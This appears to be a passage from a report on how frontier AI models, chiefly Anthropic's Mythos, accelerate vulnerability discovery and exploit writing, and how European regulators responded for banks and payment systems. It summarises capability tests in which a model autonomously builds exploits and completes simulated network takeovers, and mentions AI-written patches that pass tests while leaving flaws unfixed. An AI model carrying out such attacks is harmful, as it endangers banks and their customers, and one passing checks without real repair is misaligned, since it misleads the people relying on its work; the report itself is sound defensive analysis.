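*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes how Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked Mythos, in a paragraph of plain English, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to check them and wrote a report. The team gave each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same flaw.

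Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD, one of which found this flaw, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Mythos also found a non-critical, 16-year-old flaw in a video library that researchers had tested heavily with automated tools. The team said it had found thousands of serious flaws but could describe very few of them because over 99% of its findings were still unpatched.

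Mythos is clearly good at finding flaws, but it is less clear that it is much better than earlier models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, counted serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations. It included only organisations such as Microsoft, Oracle and Linux to keep out unreliable reports. Their disclosures were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

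Results from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, support that reading. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos found only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the older tools. Curl's code is unusually clean, so Mythos may do much better on neglected code. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, both of which save human time.

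Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But in CyberGym the model is given a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, which is closer to the first step of an attack than to discovery.

The totals for all software leave little doubt that discovery has sped up. Researchers register publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740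 in August, according to Google figures reported in Greig's *Google* (2026).

About 0.5% of the year's entries credit Anthropic, so most of the surge came from other people using other tools, although discoveries by Glasswing partners do not necessarily credit Anthropic. The pressure on defenders would have grown even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. This supports Escrivá's case, since he referred to developments in AI generally.

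### Turning flaws into exploits

The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos on flaws that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

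*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two academic benchmarks that gave similar results in May. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in the code engine of the Chrome browser. Mythos took full control of the engine with 21 of them. No other model did this in the same setup, though one did it twice with its developer's own tools. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each. Mythos exploited 157 of them as intended, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

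The ExploitGym runs had standard defences switched off, so the figure of 157 overstates likely success in real attacks. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts, and bias in the testing is unlikely to account for a gap of 21 to 0.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On the central estimate, an ability that defenders could have expected in November arrived in April. That fits Escrivá's language fairly well, because a reassessment becomes urgent when a known risk arrives well before the plans for it are ready.

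The best independent test came from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps from first exploration to full takeover and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, against 16 for Opus 4.6. In a May retest, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

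Nobody was defending these networks, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks and TARGET are presumably well defended, so the tests are much more worrying for a small supplier than for T2 itself, although an attacker trying to reach T2 might start with the supplier.

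Mythos also shortens a delay that defenders used to rely on. When a developer releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see roughly where the flaw was. Turning that knowledge into an attack used to take scarce experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and cites a 2020 sample in which 16 of 25 exploits took a month or more.

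Xiao and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave Mythos 18 Firefox patches and 21 patches for the core of Windows. It built eight working exploits from each set. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost roughly $2,000 each. Even a fairly fast corporate schedule doesn't force Windows computers to restart with a new patch until day 11.

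Writing an exploit is only one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against one component, not the full browser, and the Windows ones help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Criminals also have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit was the stage that most needed rare skills, so making it easier probably increases the number of capable attackers.

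### Repairing them

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the company said that finding flaws was no longer the main constraint on software security. The constraint was now how fast people could check, report and patch them. Its figures for open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, show where the work piles up. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted the following:

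| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside reviewers had checked only 17% of the candidates, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without an outside check. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days to repair a flaw before it is made public, so some of the backlog should clear.

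VulnCheck was much harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, only 15 more than in early September. The ledger does not match Anthropic's headline total, which rose by 208 over the two months from the 421 patches that the same researcher had recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Repairs probably stalled less than he concluded. Even on Anthropic's more favourable count, though, about seven in eight reported flaws remained unpatched.

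Maintainers also rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Among findings in the ledger with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way, Garrity found. The curl project received 45 reports through Glasswing. Its maintainer had examined 34 by early November and rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers spend time on the reports they reject, so finding flaws faster can slow down repairs.

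Companies that own their code can do far better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single Firefox release. Anthropic said that business customers had used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own software and did not have to coordinate with volunteers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's public figures exclude the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The public record may therefore understate how much the programme has achieved.

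AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models have since appeared, but a bank would be reckless to install AI-written patches in a payment system without an expert's review.

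### From the patch to the bank

A patch protects a bank only once the bank has installed it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that patching has to happen quickly across finance, its technology suppliers, and the energy and telecoms networks it depends on. She added that patching can itself cause disruption, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. On a smaller scale, the two short T2 outages of summer 2026 also followed a software update. Testing each patch for weeks lowers the risk of an outage but leaves the flaw open in the meantime.

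The easiest premise to accept is that financial firms share the affected software. Rodríguez Fernández lists Windows, Linux, the main browsers and common Java components among the products they share. Anthropic's public list of findings includes flaws in Linux, in the database PostgreSQL and in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Another flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers' devices. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw.

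However, the public tests do not show that anyone could use such a flaw to stop a payment system. A bank may run the affected program where outsiders cannot reach it, or protect it with other defences. Shared software makes simultaneous failures more likely, as the example of the 20 banks with one provider illustrated, but how much more likely depends on details that banks and operators keep secret.

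### A timing example

A simple calculation shows why speed matters so much. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real bank. Suppose that 1,000 serious flaws a year affect a bank's software, that the bank installs each patch *R* days after the flaw becomes public, and that a working exploit appears after *E* days. Each flaw is then open to attack for *R* − *E* days, or not at all if the patch comes first. The average number open at any moment is

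1,000 / 365 × max(*R* − *E*, 0).

| Exploit appears after | Repair in 90 days | Repair in 30 days | Repair in 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 241 | 77 | 14 |

If exploits take 45 days to appear, a bank that patches once a month fixes these flaws before attackers can use them. If exploits take two days, the same schedule leaves about 77 flaws open to attack at any moment. Cutting the repair time to a week reduces that to 14. If AI also doubles the number of flaws discovered, both numbers double.

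The zeros depend on every repair taking the same time. If the bank installs half its patches after one day and the other half after 59, the average is still 30 days, but with exploits after 45 days, about 19 flaws are open instead of none. A supervisor who looks only at a bank's average repair time could miss them. The calculation also counts time from the day a flaw becomes public. If an attacker finds the flaw first, it is open before a patch exists, and fast installation helps only once the patch is released.

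Most flaws never lead to a successful attack, which is the best reason to doubt that the surge in discoveries has made banks much less safe.

### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities and that this share has been stable. In the example, that would be 14 of the 1,000 flaws. If each stays open for 28 days, about one exploited flaw is open at any moment, compared with 77 that attackers could exploit. The figure for serious flaws is probably higher, since attackers prefer them.

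The number of exploited flaws can also grow while the share stays the same. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, that is about 670 out of 48,150, but about 1,400 out of 100,222. Google's much smaller count of flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds.

Attackers have so far made little use of flaws found with AI. Roughly 1% had been exploited by July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). By November, VulnCheck had found attacks on only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, one of them in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. These figures are only partly reassuring. Researchers report flaws to get them fixed before anyone exploits them, so the rate should be low if reporting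 works. The figures would also miss flaws that criminals find with AI and keep to themselves.

Google's analysts think the rise in exploitation comes mainly from attackers quickly exploiting known, high-risk flaws, rather than from many previously unknown ones. They found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches, but were cautious about how much of the change AI explains. This matches Xiao and colleagues' laboratory findings. It also suggests that installing published patches faster would help a bank more than searching for unknown flaws.

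Counting published exploits would exaggerate the danger because some of the apparent surge is junk. Peterson (2026) wrote in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's team had reviewed over 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Fake AI-written exploits for well-known flaws had become common, and the usual reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit.

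### AI and crime against banks

Anthropic's banking example is a fraud that Mythos helped a Glasswing partner bank detect and stop. A criminal took over a customer's email account, made spoofed phone calls and tried to send a $1.5 million wire transfer. The criminal deceived people and did not need to disrupt the bank's systems. Anthropic does not name the bank or say whether the criminal used AI, so the case is better evidence of AI's value in defence than of a new kind of attack.

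Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued in *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* that fraud of this kind is the more immediate problem. AI can produce many convincing messages, voices and videos, and customers who believe them authorise the payments themselves. Wagman named no particular incident, but Rodríguez Fernández cites a deepfake fraud in January 2024 that cost the engineering company Arup HK$200 million.

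In such a fraud the payment system works as intended, carrying a valid instruction quickly. The finality that protects banks from each other's failures also makes the money harder to recover. Fraud on a large scale could damage the trust Escrivá talked about, but better patching of T2 would not prevent it. The attack on ICBC in 2023, more than two years before Mythos, is closer to what he seems to have feared, because it disrupted the settlement of trades.

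### Attackers and defenders

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the most from AI in the long run. A developer who fixes a flaw removes it for every attacker, and can use a model to check new code before release. They compare Mythos with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of making software safer.

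The comparison with fuzzers is helpful but incomplete. When a fuzzer produces a crash, an expert still has to work out whether it can be exploited. Mythos can often do this too, so it is more useful to attackers than fuzzers were. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect a difficult transition in which attackers could have the advantage if AI companies are careless about releases.

Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, was more optimistic after the 271 repairs, saying that defenders finally have a chance "to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Firefox is close to an ideal case because Mozilla owns the code, has specialists to fix it and sends updates automatically to users, who only have to restart the browser. A bank with decades-old systems and several suppliers has these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all, and may wait months for a patch and then have to test it.

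Anthropic sells AI models and security tools, so it had commercial reasons to make Mythos sound impressive, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is effective advertising. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who objected in April that outsiders could not evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it. The objection was fair at the time. The British tests and the academic benchmarks have since answered most of it for exploits, but not for discovery, where Anthropic's strongest claims still rest largely on flaws that outsiders cannot examine. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells help in deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first.

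On balance, the evidence supports a reassessment more clearly than it supports the fear of an imminent collapse in payments. AI has made software flaws easier to find and much easier to exploit, and repairs have lagged in at least some widely used software. The public tests have not included a well-defended financial system, so the evidence that AI threatens one is weaker.

### Access by December 2026

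Anthropic loosened the April restriction in stages. In early June it opened Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). On 9 June it released Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than the preview. The same day it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. In October it merged Project Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*. Version 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable followed in November.

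General availability came only two months after the announcement, though with limits on the most dangerous uses. Those limits depend on the company being able to monitor how customers use its model and refuse requests, which no company can do with an open model that anyone can download and run. Breeden said in June that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that people can get around their safeguards. If that lag holds for hacking, open models would match Mythos's April abilities between August and December 2026. They may take somewhat longer because Mythos was ahead of the trend.

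## How European authorities carried out the reassessment

Five days after Escrivá spoke, his staff at the Banco de España published a more cautious version of his claim in *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026), a five-page box in the Bank's spring financial stability report. They wrote that a leap in attackers' tools "would require at least a partial reassessment" of existing cybersecurity strategies. Over the next six months, European authorities met banks, issued a warning, demanded plans and began to review them. These steps mostly concerned banks, whereas Escrivá had referred to infrastructure.

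### How an attack could become systemic

An attack is systemic if it endangers the financial system as a whole. The Bank of Spain's staff judged that, to cause a general flight of funds, attackers would have to do severe and prolonged damage to several banks at once, or to a provider that many banks use. In their view, an isolated incident would be unlikely to matter much for financial stability.

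Shared technology gives attackers the most direct way to do such damage. If they can turn a flaw into an exploit within hours, they can hit many users of the same product before most have installed the patch. The staff thought that exploits against critical parts of payment systems could disrupt or temporarily reduce transactions. The example of the 20 banks with one provider also applies here, except that an attacker can choose when the failure happens.

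The damage could also spread if customers lose confidence. They may move their money from a bank that has been attacked to one they think is safer, even if it isn't. The staff cited a 2025 paper by Kotidis and Schreft, who found that an attack on a technology provider can disrupt payments and leave banks short of cash, and a forthcoming one by Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas, who linked attacks to deposit outflows. But money that leaves one bank usually goes to another, so the system is in trouble only if customers doubt many banks at the same time.

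The staff also described how repeated serious incidents could gradually reduce banks' profits. Banks would have to spend more on security, and some would pay more to borrow. Companies that suffered attacks would become more likely to default on their loans. Banks would then enter the next recession in a weaker position. This is perhaps the most plausible scenario, because it doesn't require anyone to bring down a payment system.

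### Whether the rules still fit

The staff judged existing rules "conceptually sound". But lawmakers wrote DORA with slower, less automated and smaller-scale attacks in mind. The staff therefore wanted authorities to update their assumptions, scenarios and practices, but saw no need for an entirely new regime.

That distinction holds up well. A rule that banks must promptly repair serious flaws is still a good rule when exploits appear after two days instead of 45, but the repairs have to be faster. The staff gave the example of threat-led penetration testing. They wrote that testers now need to be able to imitate attacks that use models such as Mythos, which is difficult without access to such a model.

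The staff therefore asked for firms outside the United States to have access to Project Glasswing or something similar. They suggested the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as one place to coordinate this, and wanted Europe to develop its own capabilities. They also complained that AI developers were becoming less open. The average developer scored 41% on a transparency index compiled by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, down 17 points from 2024.

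The staff found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat and advised against alarmist interpretations. They stressed that information about Mythos came only from Anthropic, which might partly be promoting its product. This was already slightly out of date, since Britain's AI Security Institute had published its first test. But in the box's comparison with quantum computing, the staff rated the probability that AI-related cyber risks materialise as high, with a time frame of one to three years.

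Escrivá's "force us to reassess" sounds more urgent than his staff's "at least a partial reassessment", but the two are compatible, because a central bank can re-examine its defences without expecting them to fail soon. Escrivá and his staff differed more in what they wanted to reassess. He named financial infrastructure and "our cybersecurity", while they advised banks and their regulators and made no recommendation about the systems that the Bank of Spain itself helps to run.

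### From a meeting to a warning

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, which it calls significant institutions. In the last week of May, it brought supervised banks together to discuss what frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) meant for their resilience and how the banks should respond. On 3 June, Elderson told a Goldman Sachs conference in Zurich that a letter to all the banks' chief executives would follow. He said a moderate pace may once have been fast enough, but banks now had to move very quickly.

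Elderson wanted to convey urgency without causing alarm. He pointed out that no cyberattack had yet threatened the viability of a major bank, and credited years of preparation. But he also called some banks' preparedness weak and said that models like Mythos might be effective even against defences that experts had recently considered state of the art. The public evidence didn't show that Mythos was effective against such defences. The British institute had tested it on networks that nobody was defending, and Elderson cited no other test to support his remark. He may have seen confidential evidence.

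The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, used the strongest language. Its General Board, which includes Escrivá and the other governors of the national central banks, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July.

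The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) describes how faster discovery of software vulnerabilities makes it harder to test patches and still install them quickly. If too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank can't do both. The ESRB wrote that no "fully effective mitigation framework" would exist if such problems hit many institutions at the same time. It expected AI to strengthen defences too, but only gradually, over the next few years.

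Besides speed, the ESRB worried that some parties are at a disadvantage. The leading AI developers are outside the EU. Attackers can use a new model immediately, while banks have to follow rules and keep services running. Large banks can afford specialists that small banks can't, and a weak institution may affect the stability of the rest. In a background note, the ESRB (2026) also referred to a "presumably large number" of undiscovered flaws in the digital infrastructure beneath finance. The number can't be confirmed, but the discoveries of 2026 make the presumption reasonable.

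The ESRB's scenarios included a gradual loss of confidence in smaller institutions, state-backed espionage and coordinated attacks on payment, clearing and settlement systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). If false information spread at the same time, it could make any of these worse.

An ESRB warning is not binding. In this one, the ESRB told authorities to reflect the risk in their supervision and oversight, and to make sure that bank boards had plans and money to deal with it. It set them no deadline, but committed its own General Board to reviewing the matter every quarter.

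### The ECB's letter

The deadline was in the letter that Elderson had announced. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent it to the chief executives of the significant banks on 7 July, the day the warning appeared. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) called on each bank to assess without delay how the threat to it had changed. Each bank had to send its supervisors an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and a timetable.

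For the short term, Buch told banks to install patches faster and in larger numbers, get better at detecting intruders and check whether their suppliers could keep up. Internet-facing systems were the priority. For the longer term, she wanted banks to replace outdated technology and improve their ability to recover. In her account, a prudent bank assumes that attackers will get through its outer defences, so it divides its network into segments to make it harder for an intruder in one part to reach the others.

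An annex suggested exercises on harder scenarios, including large numbers of very fast attacks and the disruption of a cloud service. Such exercises could fill gaps left by the 2024 stress test. Buch offered the annex's measures for consideration. A bank had to address each area in its plan but could choose different measures.

Like the Bank of Spain's staff, Buch relied on DORA and did not announce new rules. She wrote that AI had not introduced "entirely new risks" but had greatly increased the speed and scale of existing ones. She also told banks to deal with the weaknesses supervisors had already found. That may be the most valuable instruction in the letter, because banks can act on it without further analysis.

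Banks were supposed to start work immediately, although they had almost four months to write the plan, a long time when Mythos can build some exploits in an hour. The plan was also a way for supervisors to follow the work. To free up technical staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to adjust some inspections. This was probably sensible, but supervisors have to wait five months longer for one of their regular sources of data on all the banks.

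The letter covered only banks under direct ECB supervision. Smaller banks answer to national authorities, and in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected Germany's BaFin and other national supervisors to make similar demands.

On 31 July, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) extended the advice to the rest of the financial sector. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) lists measures to prevent, detect and manage attacks, for firms to choose from according to their size and risk. For high-risk systems, it recommends considering automatic patching, with automated tests and a way to undo a patch that goes wrong. It also recommends patching backup systems, which firms might otherwise overlook.

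According to the same statement, the ESAs asked the technology companies they have designated as critical for finance how they were identifying and managing the new risks. They used the answers to plan their oversight for 2027, when they expect to examine how well prepared the companies are. This oversight matters because a bank can demand faster patches from its cloud provider but often can't credibly threaten to leave. The drawback is that examinations in 2027 would come at least nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

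### What the plans showed

By early December, the ECB had not published any findings from the plans. Buch told the euro area's finance ministers on 9 November that supervisors were assessing the plans, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). She promised feedback on good practices for the industry. In its July letter, the ECB had promised to share its conclusions with the banks but had not mentioned sharing them with the public.

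Figures from another exercise, the ECB's annual review of each bank's risks, appeared soon afterwards. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that supervisors found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The 92% is hard to interpret, since a bank with one modest shortcoming may count the same as a bank with ten serious ones. The poor scores are more worrying, but neither figure shows how banks responded to the letter.

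These figures do not necessarily contradict the progress that Elderson reported in June on the findings of the 2024 stress test. A bank may fix the weaknesses that supervisors found in 2024 and still have others, and supervisors may have become stricter as the threat grew.

On 19 November, the ECB (2026) announced that it would keep capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 and prioritise financial and operational resilience. This is consistent with the ICBC attack, which showed that capital alone does not keep a bank's systems running.

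The ECB's broader assessment had come three days earlier, in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In the foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that cyber threats and reliance on a few outside providers increased operational risk for both private firms and public authorities. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a special feature by Wendelborn and three ECB colleagues, examined how AI changes cyberattacks and defences.

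European authorities concluded that attackers could have the advantage at least in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Cheap AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, make attacks easier to launch. Defenders pay more for the most advanced models and take longer to decide, partly because of regulation. Even a bank with strong defences can suffer if a shared provider fails.

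They found that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its release. Many of these models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. On these tests, they caught up at the early end of the range that Breeden had given in June for open models. Only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests.

The study's attack data are weaker because they come from a register of publicly reported incidents that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure, which leaves out many financially motivated ransomware attacks. The register's compilers also widened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase in recorded incidents. The study is therefore better evidence of what models can do than of how often criminals attack banks.

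The European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the three ESAs, sounded calmer than Lagarde. Its *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026) described banks as resilient, with strong capital, liquidity and profits, and treated evolving operational threats as one of several reasons for vigilance. The EBA also recommended stronger defences and recovery planning, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). Their emphasis differs partly because a bank can be financially strong but technically fragile.

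The three authorities named emerging technologies and dependence on outsiders among the main vulnerabilities of the EU's financial system in their joint autumn update, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (EBA, 2026). On 3 December, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The second demand addresses the cause of the problem, because banks can't install patches that their suppliers haven't written.

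### TARGET and the central banks' own systems

None of this supervision is the reassessment that Escrivá described. Every large bank in the euro area could improve in response to the ECB's letter, and T2 could still be unchanged. Supervisors can demand plans from banks, which are separate companies under their authority, but TARGET belongs to the Eurosystem, so its central banks have to examine their own work.

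The closest match to Escrivá's sentence is a short passage in the ESRB's warning. The ESRB wrote that systemically important payment and settlement systems must stay protected, and that "public and private operators" should thoroughly review and update their cybersecurity frameworks. It added that the authorities overseeing these systems should take measures to make sure of it. The main documents of the summer compare as follows:

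| Who or what | ESRB's warning | ECB's letter | ESAs' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant banks | Yes, through supervisors | Yes | Yes |
| BME Clearing, Iberclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| SNCE, run by Iberpay | Probably | No | No |
| TARGET | Yes | No | No |
| Critical technology providers | In general terms | Through banks' contracts | Yes, through oversight |

The ESAs' statement leaves out the SNCE and TARGET because DORA doesn't cover them. Of the three documents, only the ESRB's warning covers TARGET, and it is also the only one not backed by a supervisor with powers over the operator.

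These documents do not record whether the Eurosystem has reviewed TARGET's defences since Mythos, or what it found. It may have carried out a review without publishing it, as an operator would have good reasons to keep the details quiet. The Eurosystem had been improving TARGET's continuity arrangements since the outage of February 2025, but it planned those improvements in response to an accident, before anyone outside Anthropic had used Mythos.

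Elderson mentioned in a footnote that ECB and national supervisors have rehearsed large-scale cyber incidents since 2023, including scenarios in which attackers also disable the supervisors' own systems. The rehearsals tested how well supervisors detect a crisis, share information and coordinate. This practice would help the authorities manage an attack on TARGET, but it can't show whether TARGET would withstand one.

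A useful review of TARGET would probably start with patching. T2 had two short outages after a software update, between the ESRB's adoption of its warning and the warning's publication. If a routine update can interrupt T2, a hurried patch could too. Changes to T2 can be made while it is closed, but TIPS never closes.

The review would also have to cover what a backup protects against. A second site helps when equipment fails at the first, but if both run the same software, they share its flaws, and switching sites may not stop an attacker. The ESAs similarly advised financial firms to keep backups from being exposed to the same risks as the main systems. The Eurosystem could say publicly whether it has tested this without revealing how.

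### European access to Mythos

Britain, which has left the EU, had some of the earliest access to Mythos outside the United States, through its AI Security Institute in April. CPO Magazine reported that the European Commission and several finance ministers asked Anthropic for access but did not get it. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5, which the magazine considered comparably powerful, to dozens of organisations in the EU.

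Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in early June, but Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that the restrictions still excluded euro-area banks on 8 July. By then anyone could use Claude Fable 5, though only with its safeguards. The wider programme that Anthropic introduced in October may have given European banks another way to get access. In mid-November, the ECB's economists were still concerned about unequal access.

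The ESRB asked for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models. It also warned against deals that favoured certain countries or types of institution. If a large French bank could use the best model and a Portuguese competitor could not, customers might see the French bank as safer, and the EU's single market in finance would become more fragmented.

In the spring and early summer, Mythos fitted Escrivá's account of choke points because excluded banks had no full substitute. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-5.5 less far ahead of the trend than Mythos, so OpenAI's offer closed only part of the gap. But *d*, the difficulty of substitution, fell quickly once Chinese models could match Mythos on simpler tests. A leading AI model loses much of its lead within months, while a pipeline or payment network may take years to replace.

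The dependence continues, however, because a new model soon replaces the old one. If European banks get each generation several months late, they are exposed each time during the months when defenders are least familiar with the newest abilities. Any attacker who steals or otherwise obtains a model early can use it during those months.

Escrivá was also talking about governments that use economic ties to apply pressure. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos for safety reasons, and excluding European banks did not by itself make the restriction a tool of American foreign policy. The episode is stronger evidence that Europe depends on foreign developers than that anyone has exploited this dependence. The ESRB used the terms "strategic dependency" and "geopolitical risk", which allow for such exploitation without asserting that it has happened.

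Access probably mattered less for common software than the dispute suggests. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Windows or Linux, a bank in Madrid receives the same patch as a bank in New York. Direct access matters more for code a bank wrote itself and for mistakes in its network setup, which no outside developer will repair. But a European bank that relied on Mythos to find these problems would reduce one risk while becoming more dependent on an American company. The ESRB listed reliance on a few AI providers among its concerns for that reason.

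### Objections

A sceptic could call the authorities alarmist for describing the risk as "severe" and the change as a "paradigm shift" when no AI-assisted attack had brought down a European payment system and the Bank of Spain's staff had seen no immediate systemic threat a few weeks earlier. The criticism is partly justified, because the ESRB wrote that frontier models can autonomously carry out full-scale attacks on complex systems, and the British tests support that only for simulated networks without defenders.

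The measures are easier to defend than the wording. Faster patching, tested backups and fewer obsolete systems also protect a bank from ordinary criminals and accidents, so they are worth having even if Mythos matters less than people feared. A risk can also be rated severe before anything has gone wrong, because the rating reflects how likely and how damaging an event might be. But repeated strong warnings could eventually lead banks to ignore them.

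Cost is a more serious objection for small banks, because much of the expense doesn't depend on size. Suppose round-the-clock monitoring costs €2 million a year. That is 0.1% of profits for a bank that makes €2 billion in profit, but 10% for one that makes €20 million. Elderson acknowledged the difficulty for small and medium-sized banks but refused to accept it as a reason for inaction. The ESAs allow measures in proportion to a firm's size, which lowers costs for smaller firms but leaves them with weaker protection against the same attackers.

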